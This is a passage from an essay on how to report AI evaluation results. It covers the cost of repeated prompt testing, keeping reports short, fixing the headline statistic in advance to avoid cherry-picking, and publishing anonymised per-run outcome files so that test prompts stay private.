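Testing each prompt ten times costs ten times as much as testing it once, and experts may have to classify every failure. Burnell and colleagues accept that these costs must be weighed against the consequences of failure. The test is clearly worth the money for the invoice assistant, since it would cost $10,000 at 50 cents a run and reviewed drafting would save $300,000 a day. It is not worth the money for a small firm that wants help writing newsletters.

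Long reports also go unread. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* about having to read another 186-page document every so often. But he writes that he was wrong to be skeptical of these reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. Executives are unlikely to read 186 pages before approving a product. They can read one page with the rule, the result and the recommendation, while the details go into appendices and data files for specialists to check.

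Reporting more statistics can also give a developer more chances to pick a flattering one. A report with a mean, three quantiles, two tail averages and several values of k will usually include at least one number that looks good. Choosing the main statistic in advance prevents this kind of selection, and the evaluator can still publish the others as background.

If an evaluator publishes every prompt, developers might train on them, intentionally or not, and attackers could copy the ones that work. Gray Swan keeps its test items private because of the training risk. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by instead publishing a file with an anonymous number for each prompt, its category, and the outcome and severity of every run. Readers could use the file to calculate quantiles, pass^k and the correlation between runs, and to check whether a few prompts caused most of the failures.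 An auditor who needs the wording could read it under a confidentiality agreement.
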